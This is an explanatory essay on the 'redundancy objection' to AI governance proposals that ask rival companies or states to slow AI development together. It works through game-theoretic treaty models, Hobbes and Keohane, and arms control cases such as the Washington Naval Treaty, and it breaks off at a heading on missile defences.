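# AI governance proposals that presuppose the coordination that would make them unnecessary

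## The argument and where it comes from

The redundancy objection is an argument against proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) that ask rival companies or states to hold back together. Critics argue that rivals able to cooperate that much would not need the proposal, or could use their cooperation better, while rivals unable to do so could not carry the proposal out.

Ordinary contracts seem open to the same complaint, since people who trust each other completely don't need one, and people who trust neither each other nor the courts won't sign one. Yet people sign contracts every day for leases, loans and building work, because in most dealings the parties trust each other enough to sign a contract but not enough to do without one. The dispute is over whether AI proposals have a similar middle ground, and how wide it is.

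A few companies, called frontier AI companies, develop the most capable AI systems of their time. Their work depends on compute, the computing power used to train and run these systems, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. They wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The obstacle, they wrote, is that each company and each country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down.

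A company that slows alone gives up some of its lead over the next developer while its rivals go on building. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, in a world where a sizable number of actors can build it. One careful builder therefore protects the public only from its own mistakes. Amodei favours pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it. The critic Karpf agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that a race for market share is a recipe for the worst outcomes, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. Rivals may well suspect that a leader who calls for joint restraint wants to stay in front, and that suspicion is one obstacle any agreement has to overcome.

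### The dilemma

Coordination capacity is the ability of a given set of actors to agree on terms, check compliance, punish breaches and keep the arrangement going. Let C be the amount a proposal requires. The redundancy objection runs as follows.

1. The proposal works only if the actors have coordination capacity C.
2. If they have C, the problem disappears or a better option opens to them.
3. If they lack C, the proposal fails.

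The actors either have C or lack it, so the proposal is either unnecessary or useless.

The argument is valid, so a defender of the proposal has to reject a premise. The premise about what C makes possible combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that the problem would be gone, which depends on why the actors are racing. If companies race only because each fears the others, reliable assurances could end the race. If they race for revenue, or because governments want a military advantage, they would still have a motive to race however well they could cooperate.

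The objection can also fail because being able to cooperate is different from cooperating. Friends who trust each other fully still have to choose a place to meet. If rivals with this capacity (C) would stop racing only by agreeing on limits and checking one another, then the proposal, or a close copy of it, is what stops the race, and the premise merely describes the proposal succeeding. A critic has to show that the problem would go away without any such arrangement.

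The other claim is that something better would be available. Suppose two governments could inspect each other's data centres well enough to enforce a joint slowdown. A critic might say that they could then run a single shared AI project, and should. To support this, the critic must name the alternative, show that the coordination the proposal presupposes is enough for it, and show that it would do more good. Even then the conclusion is weaker, since an inferior proposal can still be much better than nothing if the actors, for reasons of domestic politics or habit, never adopt the better one.

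Defenders can reply in three ways. The most direct is to argue that the proposal needs less capacity to coordinate than the better option does. Suppose this capacity is scored from 0 to 10. A joint limit on training needs 4, the better option needs 7, and the race would end by itself only at 9. Actors who score between 4 and 7 can use the limit but can do nothing better. Most people who sign contracts are in a similar position. The objection succeeds only if the limit really needs a score as high as 7. However, a single scale makes the argument look stronger than it is, because capacity consists of several abilities, and actors can have some without the others. Two companies might be able to monitor each other while competition law forbids them to agree on anything. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, conceded that some of the most useful forms of coordination between companies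 are "legally challenging" and would need government support. In such a case the companies lack legal permission, and more trust between them would not change that.

Another reply is that a proposal need not fail outright when capacity falls short, because it can be partially implemented, with fewer members, weaker limits, less checking or a shorter life. How much good this does depends on the problem. Where each actor's restraint removes a share of the harm, half the members may deliver roughly half the benefit, although outsiders gain from it without contributing (free-riding). Where a single hold-out can undo everyone else's effort, half the members may achieve nothing, and may even do damage if cautious actors slow down and let reckless ones catch up.

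The remaining reply to the dilemma is that work on a proposal can itself create C, the capacity that the dilemma assumes actors either have or lack before they begin. Negotiators learn what the other side cares about, and inspectors develop methods that did not exist when talks opened. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement were relying on this when they asked for the means to slow down as an option in reserve, leaving open whether anyone should use it. But talks can also fail and leave the parties more suspicious than before, so the reply needs evidence from cases in which cooperation did grow.

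The argument leads to four questions about any proposal of this type. What cooperation does the proposal need? Would that much cooperation remove the problem, or permit something better than the proposal? What would a partial version achieve? Does working towards the proposal create new cooperation?

The three steps of Amodei's plan need very different amounts of cooperation. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. A company can take this step without its rivals' consent, and Anthropic committed to it alone. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei presented the evaluators as the key to checking that parties keep any commitment to pacing. If he is right, the first step also supplies part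 of the capacity that the other two need.

The later questions depend on an agreement's counterfactual effect, the difference it made compared with what the parties would have done without it. Compliance alone doesn't show this effect, because members may all obey a treaty that only requires what they would have done anyway, and a treaty that many of them break may still have changed a good deal.

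### From Hobbes to world government

The problem appears in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes argued that without a common power to enforce promises, people cannot rely on one another, and their rivalry becomes a war of all against all. They escape by covenanting with each other to obey a sovereign. But that covenant is itself a promise, and no sovereign yet exists to enforce it. In *Hobbes's social contract* (1987), a chapter of her book *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition*, the philosopher Jean Hampton asked how people who can cooperate on almost nothing in Hobbes's state of nature can cooperate on setting up a sovereign. Zenzinger, who reviewed the book, paired this with the opposite question of why rational people who see the benefits of cooperation do not simply cooperate and avoid the war. Together, the two questions make up the redundancy objection, applied to government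 itself.

Hampton answered that setting up a sovereign is easier than keeping ordinary promises. In the state of nature people face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual refusal. In choosing a ruler, by contrast, everyone would most like to rule but prefers any single ruler to none, so they need to settle on one candidate, by bargaining, side payments or repeated ballots. Once they have, each person submits for fear of the combined strength of the ruler and the ruler's followers. Hampton's argument is a version of the reply that the proposal needs less capacity than the cooperation it is meant to produce.

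Zenzinger doubted that Hampton's account works. Hampton blamed the original conflict on short-sighted people, who ignore the long-term gains from cooperation, and Zenzinger objected that such people cannot bargain or vote strategically. A population of only prudent people could do both but would have no war to escape. Hampton's account therefore needs enough short-sighted people to cause conflict and enough prudent ones to end it.

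He tried to calculate where that mixture lies, assuming that mutual cooperation is worth three times as much as mutual refusal. If prudent people recognise one another half the time, his formula has them cooperating only when they make up more than 60 per cent of the population. If they recognise one another 70 per cent of the time, about 42 per cent is enough. His formula counts people who are both short-sighted and bad at recognising prudence twice, so these thresholds are about six to ten points too high, but correcting them does not change the pattern. When recognition is poor, a prudent majority can be stuck in conflict and still be large enough to set up a sovereign and force the rest to submit. As recognition improves, conflict persists only if the prudent are a minority, and a minority will struggle to compel everyone else. Hobbes's remedy is therefore both needed and possible for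 some populations, but that range narrows as people get better at telling whom they can trust. *Hampton's justificatory strategy* (2012) records that Hampton herself thought the fundamental flaw in Hobbes was a different one, that his subjects can never give up their right of self-defence.

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that cooperation becomes harder as the number of people grows. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each knows the other's mind and sees that the plan will fail if he drops out. With a thousand owners, according to *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, each tries to leave the trouble and expense to the others. Hume thought government solves this by giving a few magistrates an immediate interest in enforcing the rules. The other owners do not have to become better neighbours, so this is another remedy that requires less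 cooperation than it produces. Hampton used a smaller version of the meadow, with three owners of whom two must work, to show that free-riding is not always a prisoner's dilemma. An owner does better to help if exactly one of the others has agreed to, but better to stay at home if both have. Neither choice is best in every case, and an owner who knows that her help will decide the matter has a selfish reason to give it.

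Proposals for world government attracted the same criticism in the 1940s. In the journal *Christianity and Crisis*, the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr (1942) described a split between idealists who wanted a single global government and realists who doubted that it was possible. In "The Illusion of World Government", published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1949, he argued that governments rest on communities that already exist and have little power to create them. Peoples who would accept a common authority must already share much of the trust that its advocates hoped it would bring.

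Social scientists later generalized the point. Bates (1988), in *Contra Contractarianism*, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), observed that an institution for cooperation is itself a collective good. People benefit from it whether or not they helped to build it, so they have the same reason to free-ride on building it as they had on the original task. Ostrom treated this as a puzzle rather than proof that such institutions could not arise, since much of her book concerns communities that had built them anyway. The economist Gary Libecap, whose work is compared with Ostrom's in *Contracting and the Commons*, likewise treats negotiation over property rights as a collective action problem. The strategist Colin Gray used a version of the argument against arms control, and the economist Scott Barrett found a related paradox in environmental treaties.

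### Keohane's reply

An international regime is a set of principles, norms, rules and procedures on which governments' expectations converge, such as the postwar rules on trade. Governments build regimes to make agreements easier to reach, but building a regime itself requires agreement. In *The Demand for International Regimes*, the political scientist Robert Keohane (1982) asked why governments do not skip building regimes and settle each matter as it arises.

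Keohane (1984) began his argument in *After Hegemony* with the conditions under which regimes would be worthless, which he took from the economist Ronald Coase. In his example, soot from a paint factory falls on a laundry's washing. The laundry could avoid the damage by spending $20,000 on indoor drying, and the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. Even if the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can pay it something between those sums to stop. Both are then better off, and no regulator has to step in. This result depends on clear legal liability, perfect information and costless bargaining, none of which exists in world politics. Regimes are useful because they partly make up for the lack, by giving governments a standing place to negotiate, a record of who has kept their word, and a way to trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another.

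Keohane therefore expected governments to build a regime only when agreements reached one at a time cost more than the same agreements inside a regime plus the cost of setting it up. Let *a* be the cost of an agreement outside a regime, *r* its cost inside one, *F* the cost of founding the regime, and *n* the number of agreements. The regime is worth founding when *na* > *F* + *nr*, or *n* > *F*/(*a* − *r*). If *a* is 10, *r* is 4 and *F* is 30, it takes more than five agreements. The two halves of the redundancy objection are limiting cases of this model. If agreement costs nothing, *a* is zero and no number of agreements justifies a regime. If *F* is more than the parties can bear, no regime forms. Between these cases, where bargaining is, in Keohane's phrase, "difficult but not impossible", regimes are worth having.

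This shows that a middle ground can exist, but not that any particular proposal falls within it. Keohane argued that governments need enough interests in common for every essential member to gain. They also need to know a good deal about each other's intentions, so he expected secretive governments to make worse partners. His examples come mostly from trade and money, where a cheated party can usually recover and retaliate later.

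Keohane also argued that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, which bears on the idea of C as a fixed threshold. The relationships and flows of information that grow up around a regime make it easier to continue, and members may obey rules they dislike because a replacement would be so hard to negotiate. He drew support from Oliver Williamson's model of cartels, in which a group of firms settles at either a high or a low level of cooperation, and conditions must be much better to lift the group to the high level than to keep it there. As evidence he pointed to the international trade and monetary regimes, which outlived the American dominance that had produced them, although he acknowledged that both weakened in the 1970s.

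If that is right, C is two quantities, a larger one for founding an arrangement and a smaller one for keeping it. A proposal can then be worth pursuing even when the founding conditions will not last, provided that its backers are ready when those conditions occur. But the same inertia tends to prolong rivalry after conditions improve. Keohane thought that starting a regime usually took either a dominant state or a sudden shock. After 1945 the dominant state was the United States, and in the 1970s the shock was the oil crisis, which led consuming countries to found the International Energy Agency.

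## When an agreement is both possible and useful

Keohane's middle ground consists of problems that rivals can settle, but only by building an institution. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps identify these problems.

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to hold back on AI development or press on. Each scores 3 if both hold back and 1 if both press on, and a company that holds back alone scores 0. Whether an agreement is both possible and useful then depends on what a company scores if it presses on alone.

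If that score is 4, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, like the people in Hampton's reading of Hobbes. Pressing on scores 4 rather than 3 against a rival that holds back, and 1 rather than 0 against a rival that doesn't, so both press on and end with 1 when they could have had 3. If the score is 2, they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. Mutual restraint is stable because neither company gains by pressing on alone. A mutual race is also stable, because neither wants to be the only one to stop.

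A company's confidence that its rival will hold back affects its best choice in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. In the assurance game, holding back earns 3*p* on average and pressing on earns 1 + *p*, so a company does better to hold back once *p* passes one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, pressing on earns 1 + 3*p*, which is more than 3*p* whatever the value of *p*. Two companies in an assurance game may both want to stop but keep racing because each puts the chance of the other's restraint at 40 per cent. An agreement that raised the figure to 60 per cent would end the race without penalties. Contrary to the redundancy objection, the companies would need this agreement even though they could easily keep it.

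Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation*, concluded from a set of simple models that states struggle to cooperate voluntarily or to enforce agreements, but find it relatively easy to coordinate. His leading example was the eradication of smallpox. Ruhr University Bochum's lecture slides of the same title (2021) explain that a country that eliminates the disease at home while it persists abroad does worse than one that only controls it. Once every other country has eliminated it, the last one gains by doing the same, because everyone can then stop giving a costly and risky vaccine. This makes eradication an assurance game among all governments. In *The Paris Agreement*, a talk on climate policy, Barrett (2016) called the international system "very bad at enforcement" and "very good at coordination", and urged negotiators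 to look for the parts of a problem that need only coordination, such as technical standards for ships and aircraft. The evidence is a few successes and some theory, and no government wanted to keep smallpox. An AI race in which each side hopes for a lasting commercial or military advantage looks more like the prisoner's dilemma.

### How many countries will join

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied what countries can achieve in a prisoner's dilemma when no third party can enforce a treaty. A self-enforcing agreement is one that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He found that when many countries share the resource, such agreements can achieve little more than no agreement would. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, gave a version that needs only arithmetic.

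Suppose *N* identical countries each decide whether to act, for example by cutting pollution. Acting costs a country *c* and gives every country, itself included, a benefit *b*. Assume *b* is less than *c*, so no country would act alone, and *c* is less than *Nb*, so every country is better off if they all act. Whatever the others do, a country saves *c* − *b* by doing nothing.

Now suppose each country can choose whether to sign a treaty. Members decide together whether to act, while non-members decide individually and do nothing. If *k* members act, each gets *kb* − *c*, and if none do, each gets zero, so they act when *kb* is at least *c*. Let *k*\* be the smallest whole number *k* that meets this condition.

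A treaty of exactly *k*\* members is self-enforcing. If one member leaves, the rest would lose by continuing to act, so they stop, and the leaver ends with nothing, which is no better than what it had. An outsider already gets *k*\**b* without acting. Joining would bring it one more *b* at a cost of *c*, so it stays out. A larger treaty does not last, because the others would keep acting if any one member left, and that member would gain *c* − *b*.

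Suppose there are 100 countries and acting costs each country 9.5. Each action is worth 1 to every country if the problem is large and 0.105 if it is small.

| | Large problem (*b* = 1) | Small problem (*b* = 0.105) |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that join | 10 | 91 |
| Gain to each member | 0.5 | 0.055 |
| Gain to each outsider | 10 | 9.555 |
| Total gain | 905 | 91 |
| Total gain if all 100 acted | 9,050 | 100 |
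| Share of the possible gain | 10% | 91% |

Each country that acts adds *Nb* − *c* to the world's total, so the share of the possible gain that a treaty captures equals the share of countries that join. Countries join in large numbers only when each action is worth little to them. Barrett concluded that the world's governments can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains are small, or in his words "when a global agreement isn't really needed". This result, known as the paradox of cooperation, closely resembles the redundancy objection.

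In the table, the ten-member treaty on the large problem is worth 905, about ten times as much as the nearly universal treaty on the small one. Ranking the two by membership, or by how close they come to the ideal, would put the less valuable treaty first. A critic may well be right that the best outcome is out of reach, but a treaty that falls short of it may still be the most valuable one available.

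The 90 outsiders share 900 of the 905 without contributing anything, and the ten members share 5. Each country wants the treaty to exist but wants others to be the members. Barrett pointed out that if countries chose one after another, the first 90 would stay out and leave the last ten to sign. Real governments have no fixed order and may spend years waiting for each other. If the cost rose even slightly, from 9.5 to 10.1, ten members would no longer break even, and the treaty would fail unless an eleventh joined.

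Small groups can cooperate much more easily in this model. Two countries can always sustain full cooperation, even when a great deal is at stake. If each action costs the country taking it 9.5 and gives every country a benefit of 9, neither country acts alone, but each gains 8.5 when both act. If a third country with the same costs and benefits is added, the treaty still has two members, and the third country gains 18 without acting. The paradox is therefore a weak argument against an agreement between two dominant powers, provided that no third party matters to the outcome.

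### Repeated dealings

Governments deal with each other for decades, so it seems that patient countries, however many there are, could sustain cooperation if each threatened to end it forever once anyone cheated. Barrett objected that nobody should believe this threat, because after a breach all the countries, including the victims, would do better to forgive and start again.

He therefore looked for punishments that the punishers would want to carry out. In his scheme, the cheat must act for a period while the others stand idle and collect the benefit *b*. They prefer this to forgiving at once only if *b* is at least *Nb* − *c*, so *N* can be at most 1 + *c*/*b*. With a cost of 9.5, that allows ten countries when the benefit is 1 and 91 when it is 0.105, as in the table. Repetition adds nothing here, because in a large group on a serious problem the punishers lose too much by punishing.

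Barrett also found that assuming perfect compliance did not increase the treaty's membership. The worst a cheating member can do is behave like an outsider, so a threat strong enough to keep countries from leaving is also strong enough to make them comply. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024), a survey of economic models of climate treaties, disagrees and argues that compliance can be harder to secure than membership. Members adjust at once when a country openly stays out, but a country that joins and cheats in secret benefits from their full effort until they find out.

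How ambitious a treaty can be depends partly on verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping the agreement. Harstad gave a formula for a treaty whose members suspend cooperation for a fixed time after they detect a breach. Suppose that members value next year's gains at 90 per cent of this year's and have agreed on the cuts that are jointly best for them. If a breach suspends cooperation for five years, members comply as long as they expect at least a 27 per cent chance that a breach will be detected. With a two-year suspension, the required chance is about 58 per cent, and with a one-year suspension even certain detection would not be enough. A treaty with shallower cuts can work with a lower chance of detection.

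### What changes the result

For decades, economists supported the paradox mainly with particular payoff functions and computer simulations, according to *International Environmental Agreements and the Paradox of Cooperation* (Finus, Furini and Rohrer, 2021). *Barrett's paradox of cooperation* (Finus, Furini and Rohrer, 2024) replaced the simulations with a complete algebraic proof covering the size of stable treaties, the gains they achieve and the gains they could have achieved. The paradox therefore does not depend on the particular numbers modellers chose.

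The proof leaves open whether real governments fit its assumptions, some of which matter a good deal. In *The efficacy of international environmental agreements when adaptation matters*, Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2021) let countries protect themselves against damage as well as prevent it. They found that the paradox survived except when prevention and protection reinforce each other, a case they thought the evidence did not support. Differences between countries do more to weaken the paradox. *The anti paradox of cooperation* reports that the right kind and degree of difference can reverse it, although economists had long assumed that differences make agreement harder.

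The worked example suggests why. An eleventh country would need a payment of 8.5 to join the treaty on the large problem. Each of the others would gain only 1 from its joining, so at least nine would have to share the payment, and each would rather the others paid. But if a single country gained 9 from every action taken abroad, it would pay the 8.5 itself, and do so for every country in turn. This is one way a dominant state can establish a regime. Harstad cites one model in which a large coalition of very unequal countries could form only with payments, but another in which payments increased pollution.

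Trade penalties can change the outcome. Ruhr University Bochum's slides give the condition for countries to join a treaty whose members refuse to trade with outsiders, as the ozone treaty's members agreed to do for the chemicals it covers. Suppose each lost trading partner costs a country 0.5 on the large problem. A country that joins loses its trade with those outside, and one that stays out loses its trade with those inside. Once more than 58 others have joined, the net trade a country keeps by joining is worth more than the 8.5 that joining costs, so every country still outside wants to join. The world then gets the full 9,050. Below that number, members do better to leave, and the treaty collapses.

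The penalty has turned a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game, with the same risk that nobody starts. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, likewise found that linking trade to a shared problem produces a coordination game at best. The members also have to be willing to impose the penalty. When 99 countries shut out one, each member loses 0.5 and the outsider loses 49.5. When the world is split in half, the members lose about as much as the outsiders, so they will be tempted to drop the ban.

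A known threshold can have a similar effect. If catastrophe follows when emissions pass a certain level, and a few large emitters can keep the world below it, each has a selfish reason to limit its emissions once it trusts the others to do the same. But *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* reports Barrett and Dannenberg's finding that the game reverts to a prisoner's dilemma if nobody knows where the threshold lies. AI developers are in that position, since no one can say at what level of capability a system becomes uncontrollable.

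Members can also attract more countries by asking less of them. In Harstad's model, each country chooses how far to cut, and every further cut costs more than the last. Members of a larger coalition cut more deeply, so membership costs more. In convenient units, each member of a three-country coalition gains 2, the same as it would gain if it left. Each member of a four-country coalition gains 4.5 but would gain 6 if it left, so the fourth leaves. The limit of three holds however serious the problem is. In the simpler model, one departure ended everyone's effort, but here the remaining members only cut a little less, so a country loses much less by leaving.

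Now suppose the negotiators are less ambitious, and each counts the others' benefits at a tenth of their value when choosing its own cut. A coalition of any given size then cuts less, but the largest stable one grows from three members to 21. Each of the 21 cuts as much as each of the three did, so the total cut is seven times as large. Harstad expected this to work only where there are many more countries to recruit and few that would have joined anyway. Barrett reached a related conclusion in *Consensus Treaties*, that countries often do better with a treaty designed for everyone than with an ambitious one that most of them don't join.

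Larger agreements can also be stable if each country expects others to react when it leaves. Four members are still unstable, because a country that leaves knows that the other three will stay. Five are stable, because one departure would leave an unstable four, which would then shrink to three, and no member wants to cause that. Harstad lists the next stable sizes as eight, 13 and 20. All these results are theoretical, and climate agreements offer little evidence to test them, since Harstad counts only two global ones, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. But in all the models, the capacity a treaty requires depends partly on its design.

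### How efforts combine

In every example so far except smallpox and the threshold, efforts add up, so partial implementation is useful almost from the start. The main threat to its value is leakage, where an activity that members give up moves to countries outside the treaty.

Smallpox was a weakest-link problem, meaning that the outcome depended on the least restrained actor. If ninety-nine countries eliminated the disease and the hundredth did not, all of them had to keep vaccinating. The incentives are better, however, because the last country to join secures the whole benefit. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, argued that containing a pandemic is also a weakest-link problem, and warned against assuming that countries will coordinate on their own. In experiments, even identical players often fail to coordinate. Coordination is harder still when countries have different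 costs and benefits, because the one that must do the most may gain the least.

An agreement that every member must keep becomes less reliable as membership grows. If each member independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 86 per cent with three members and only 60 per cent with ten. AI agreements face this problem if a single reckless developer could cause a disaster that harms everyone. A treaty would then need every developer able to build such a dangerous system to comply, and a proposal that reduces the number of these developers could do as much good as one that makes each of them more trustworthy.

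An agreement that covers only some developers can also delay a dangerous capability. Suppose the members would reach the capability in 12 months and the fastest non-member in 18. If the members pause for three months, it arrives three months later. If they pause for two years, the non-member builds it in month 18 anyway. The delay is therefore the length of the pause or the members' lead over the fastest non-member, whichever is shorter. Here the lead is six months, so the agreement can't delay the capability longer than that, however much the members trust one another.

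Partial implementation still has value under this rule, but its value is limited by who stays outside. Suppose two non-members would arrive in months 18 and 24. Recruiting the slower one adds nothing to the possible delay, while recruiting the faster one doubles it from six months to 12. An agreement among a few leaders can therefore allow as long a delay as one with dozens of signatories, provided it includes the right ones.

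Members can use their lead over a non-member only once. If they are six months ahead, a six-month pause lets the non-member catch up. Members who consider the non-member more reckless than themselves would pause for less than their full lead. They would also want to know in advance what they could accomplish during the pause, since six months would be very valuable if researchers were close to a method for controlling the system and of little value if they had no idea how to begin.

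How long a pause can last depends on the members' lead during the pause, which may differ from their lead before it. A non-member that learns mostly by copying the leaders will slow down when they do, so the pause can last longer than the original lead would have allowed. If the leaders' staff and investors move to the non-member, the lead shrinks faster. Members that stop training new systems but keep publishing their methods would shorten their own pause.

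## Arms limits between the United States and the Soviet Union

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of agreements limiting their nuclear weapons while each was preparing to destroy the other. Critics raised the redundancy objection against these agreements long before anyone raised it about AI, and enough of the treaties have now ended to test it.

The best-known version comes from Colin Gray, whose work influenced US nuclear policy from the 1970s onwards. In *House of Cards* (1992) he argued that the more inclined states are to fight each other, the less willing they are to accept limits on their weapons. He called this the arms control paradox. Payne's tribute to his colleague, *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2020), explained that hostility makes states both want weapons and refuse to give them up. If the hostility ends they can agree on limits, but by then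 the limits no longer matter much. Gray concluded that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant".

Gray's account supports the second premise of the redundancy objection, that actors with the necessary coordination capacity (C) no longer have the problem. In his account, states acquire C through friendly relations, which also remove the danger. If hostile states can acquire C in some other way, his account no longer supports the premise.

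Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, applied the paradox to Russia and China in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He observed that the United States neither wants nor needs arms agreements with Britain or France. It does want them with Moscow and Beijing, but he saw no reason for those governments to bargain away forces they are building up to displace American power. He would keep talking to both but not negotiate. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, went further and concluded that the United States would probably be safer without the kind of treaties it has usually signed. Some people on the other side of the debate accept part of the argument. Payne cites Harold Brown, defence secretary under President Carter, who thought that relations between the superpowers shaped the results of arms talks far more than the reverse.

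Brown described only a tendency, which is not enough to support Gray's conclusion. Suppose that hostility between two states runs from 0 to 1, that their need for a limit equals their hostility, *h*, and that their chance of agreeing on one is 1 − *h*. The expected value of seeking a limit is then *h*(1 − *h*), which is zero for perfect friends and for implacable enemies, and highest when *h* is one half. Gray's conclusion holds only if the chance of agreement reaches zero before the need becomes serious. The evidence on this is how hostile the parties were when they signed each treaty, and whether the treaty then changed what they built.

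### Why enemies might agree

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin set out the opposing theory in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined arms control as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that make war less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for. The definition allows for hostility, since two governments may disagree about everything else and still both want to avoid a nuclear war that neither intended.

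They feared a crisis in which each side attacks because it thinks the other is about to. Suppose each side puts the damage from being struck first at 100. Striking first destroys many of the enemy's missiles and weakens its retaliation, so the attacker suffers only 60. A side that waits expects damage of 100 times the probability that the other is about to strike, so it does better to attack once that probability passes 60 per cent. Suppose instead that both sides keep their missiles on submarines that no first strike can find. Striking first then hardly weakens the retaliation, so the attacker suffers 95 and does better to attack only if the probability passes 95 per cent. War by mistake becomes less likely, even though the two sides are no friendlier than before.

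Missile defences threatened this kind of stability, because a side with a good defence could strike first and hope to stop the weakened reply. They were also expensive. In *No Losers*, Perkovich quotes a secret letter of January 1967 from President Lyndon Johnson to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. Johnson wrote that he was under pressure to build a missile defence and more weapons to penetrate a Soviet one. He expected Moscow to feel compelled to do the same, and both sides to incur "colossal costs" without becoming much safer. Johnson was describing a two-player prisoner's dilemma, in which Barrett's model allows full cooperation.

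### What inspectors learn

Enemies rarely agree on arms limits, even when they have much to gain from them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, pointed out that fear of secret cheating cannot explain this by itself, because a state can prove its compliance by allowing inspections. They argued that the difficulty is that inspections would reveal more than compliance.

Their model has one state that might arm and another that wants to check. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 1 a year and has a 10 per cent chance each year of producing the weapon. Compared with having no deal, the weapon is worth 60 to the cheat and the deal is worth 10. A year of cheating is then worth 5 on average, which is 10 per cent of 60, minus the cost of 1. The cheat loses the deal if the weapon appears or if the other state detects the programme first. If the chance of detection is *q*,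 the expected loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9*q*), and cheating stops being worthwhile once *q* reaches 44 per cent. For a weapon that takes longer to build, with a 5 per cent chance each year, a 16 per cent chance of detection is enough.

To have a 44 per cent chance of detecting cheating, inspectors may have to visit bases where they would also learn how to attack the missiles. The inspected state might then refuse any inspection that gives more than a 30 per cent chance, for fear that the other side would gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal. No level of inspection satisfies both governments, so they go on arming although both would prefer a limit. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. Without it, they showed, a deal would always be possible however strong the temptation to cheat, because inspections could be as thorough as necessary.

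The theory predicts that rivals will agree on limits without inspections where spies and satellites can see enough. Where they can't, rivals will agree only if inspectors can check compliance without learning too much else. Hostility still matters, since a friend would not use the information to attack. But Coe and Vaynman, unlike Gray, expect two enemies to limit one weapon while failing to limit another.

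Iraq is their example of the third outcome. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and it had suspended the programmes by 1996. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed its people in earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman believe that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. But Iraq intended to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, so any such deal would have required permanent inspections.

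### Battleships

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The treaty allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the parties stopped most construction for ten years.

All five parties had fought on the winning side in the First World War, so they were not enemies, but Japan and the United States were suspicious of each other and had already begun a naval race. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons*, notes that an agreement had seemed unlikely. The limits led the United States to scrap most of the capital ships it had under construction, and Coe and Vaynman found that the great powers spent less on large warships for over a decade. The parties shifted some of their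 effort to cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit, until another treaty, signed in London in 1930, covered those too.

Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and was free of all limits at the end of 1936. Gray's motto for such episodes was, "If peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" The treaty restrained the five powers while they were on tolerable terms, but it ended five years before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Dodge writes that Japan and Germany built far more than the Washington agreements allowed, but Germany never signed them and instead broke the limits of the Treaty of Versailles. According to Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), Japan did cheat, but the British Admiralty thought that any large excess would soon be discovered even without inspections. The U.S. Naval Institute's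 *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) cites the same treaties as proof that naval limits can benefit everyone.

Gray is right that the Washington Naval Treaty could not restrain a government bent on conquest. But without it, the United States, Britain and Japan would almost certainly have built many more battleships in the 1920s, so the treaty was neither impossible nor unimportant.

The governments that limited battleships also tried to limit armies and air forces, and failed. Gray's theory has trouble explaining the difference, because relations between the governments were the same in both sets of talks. Coe and Vaynman attribute it to the weapons. Battleships took years to build, in open yards where spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and any country with conscription could expand its army quickly, so France insisted on inspections.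 Britain refused them because its stocks of war material had run so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Friendly relations did not solve the problem, because Britain was worried partly that France, which was relying on a British guarantee against German attack, would learn of the shortages.

### Missiles and missile defences

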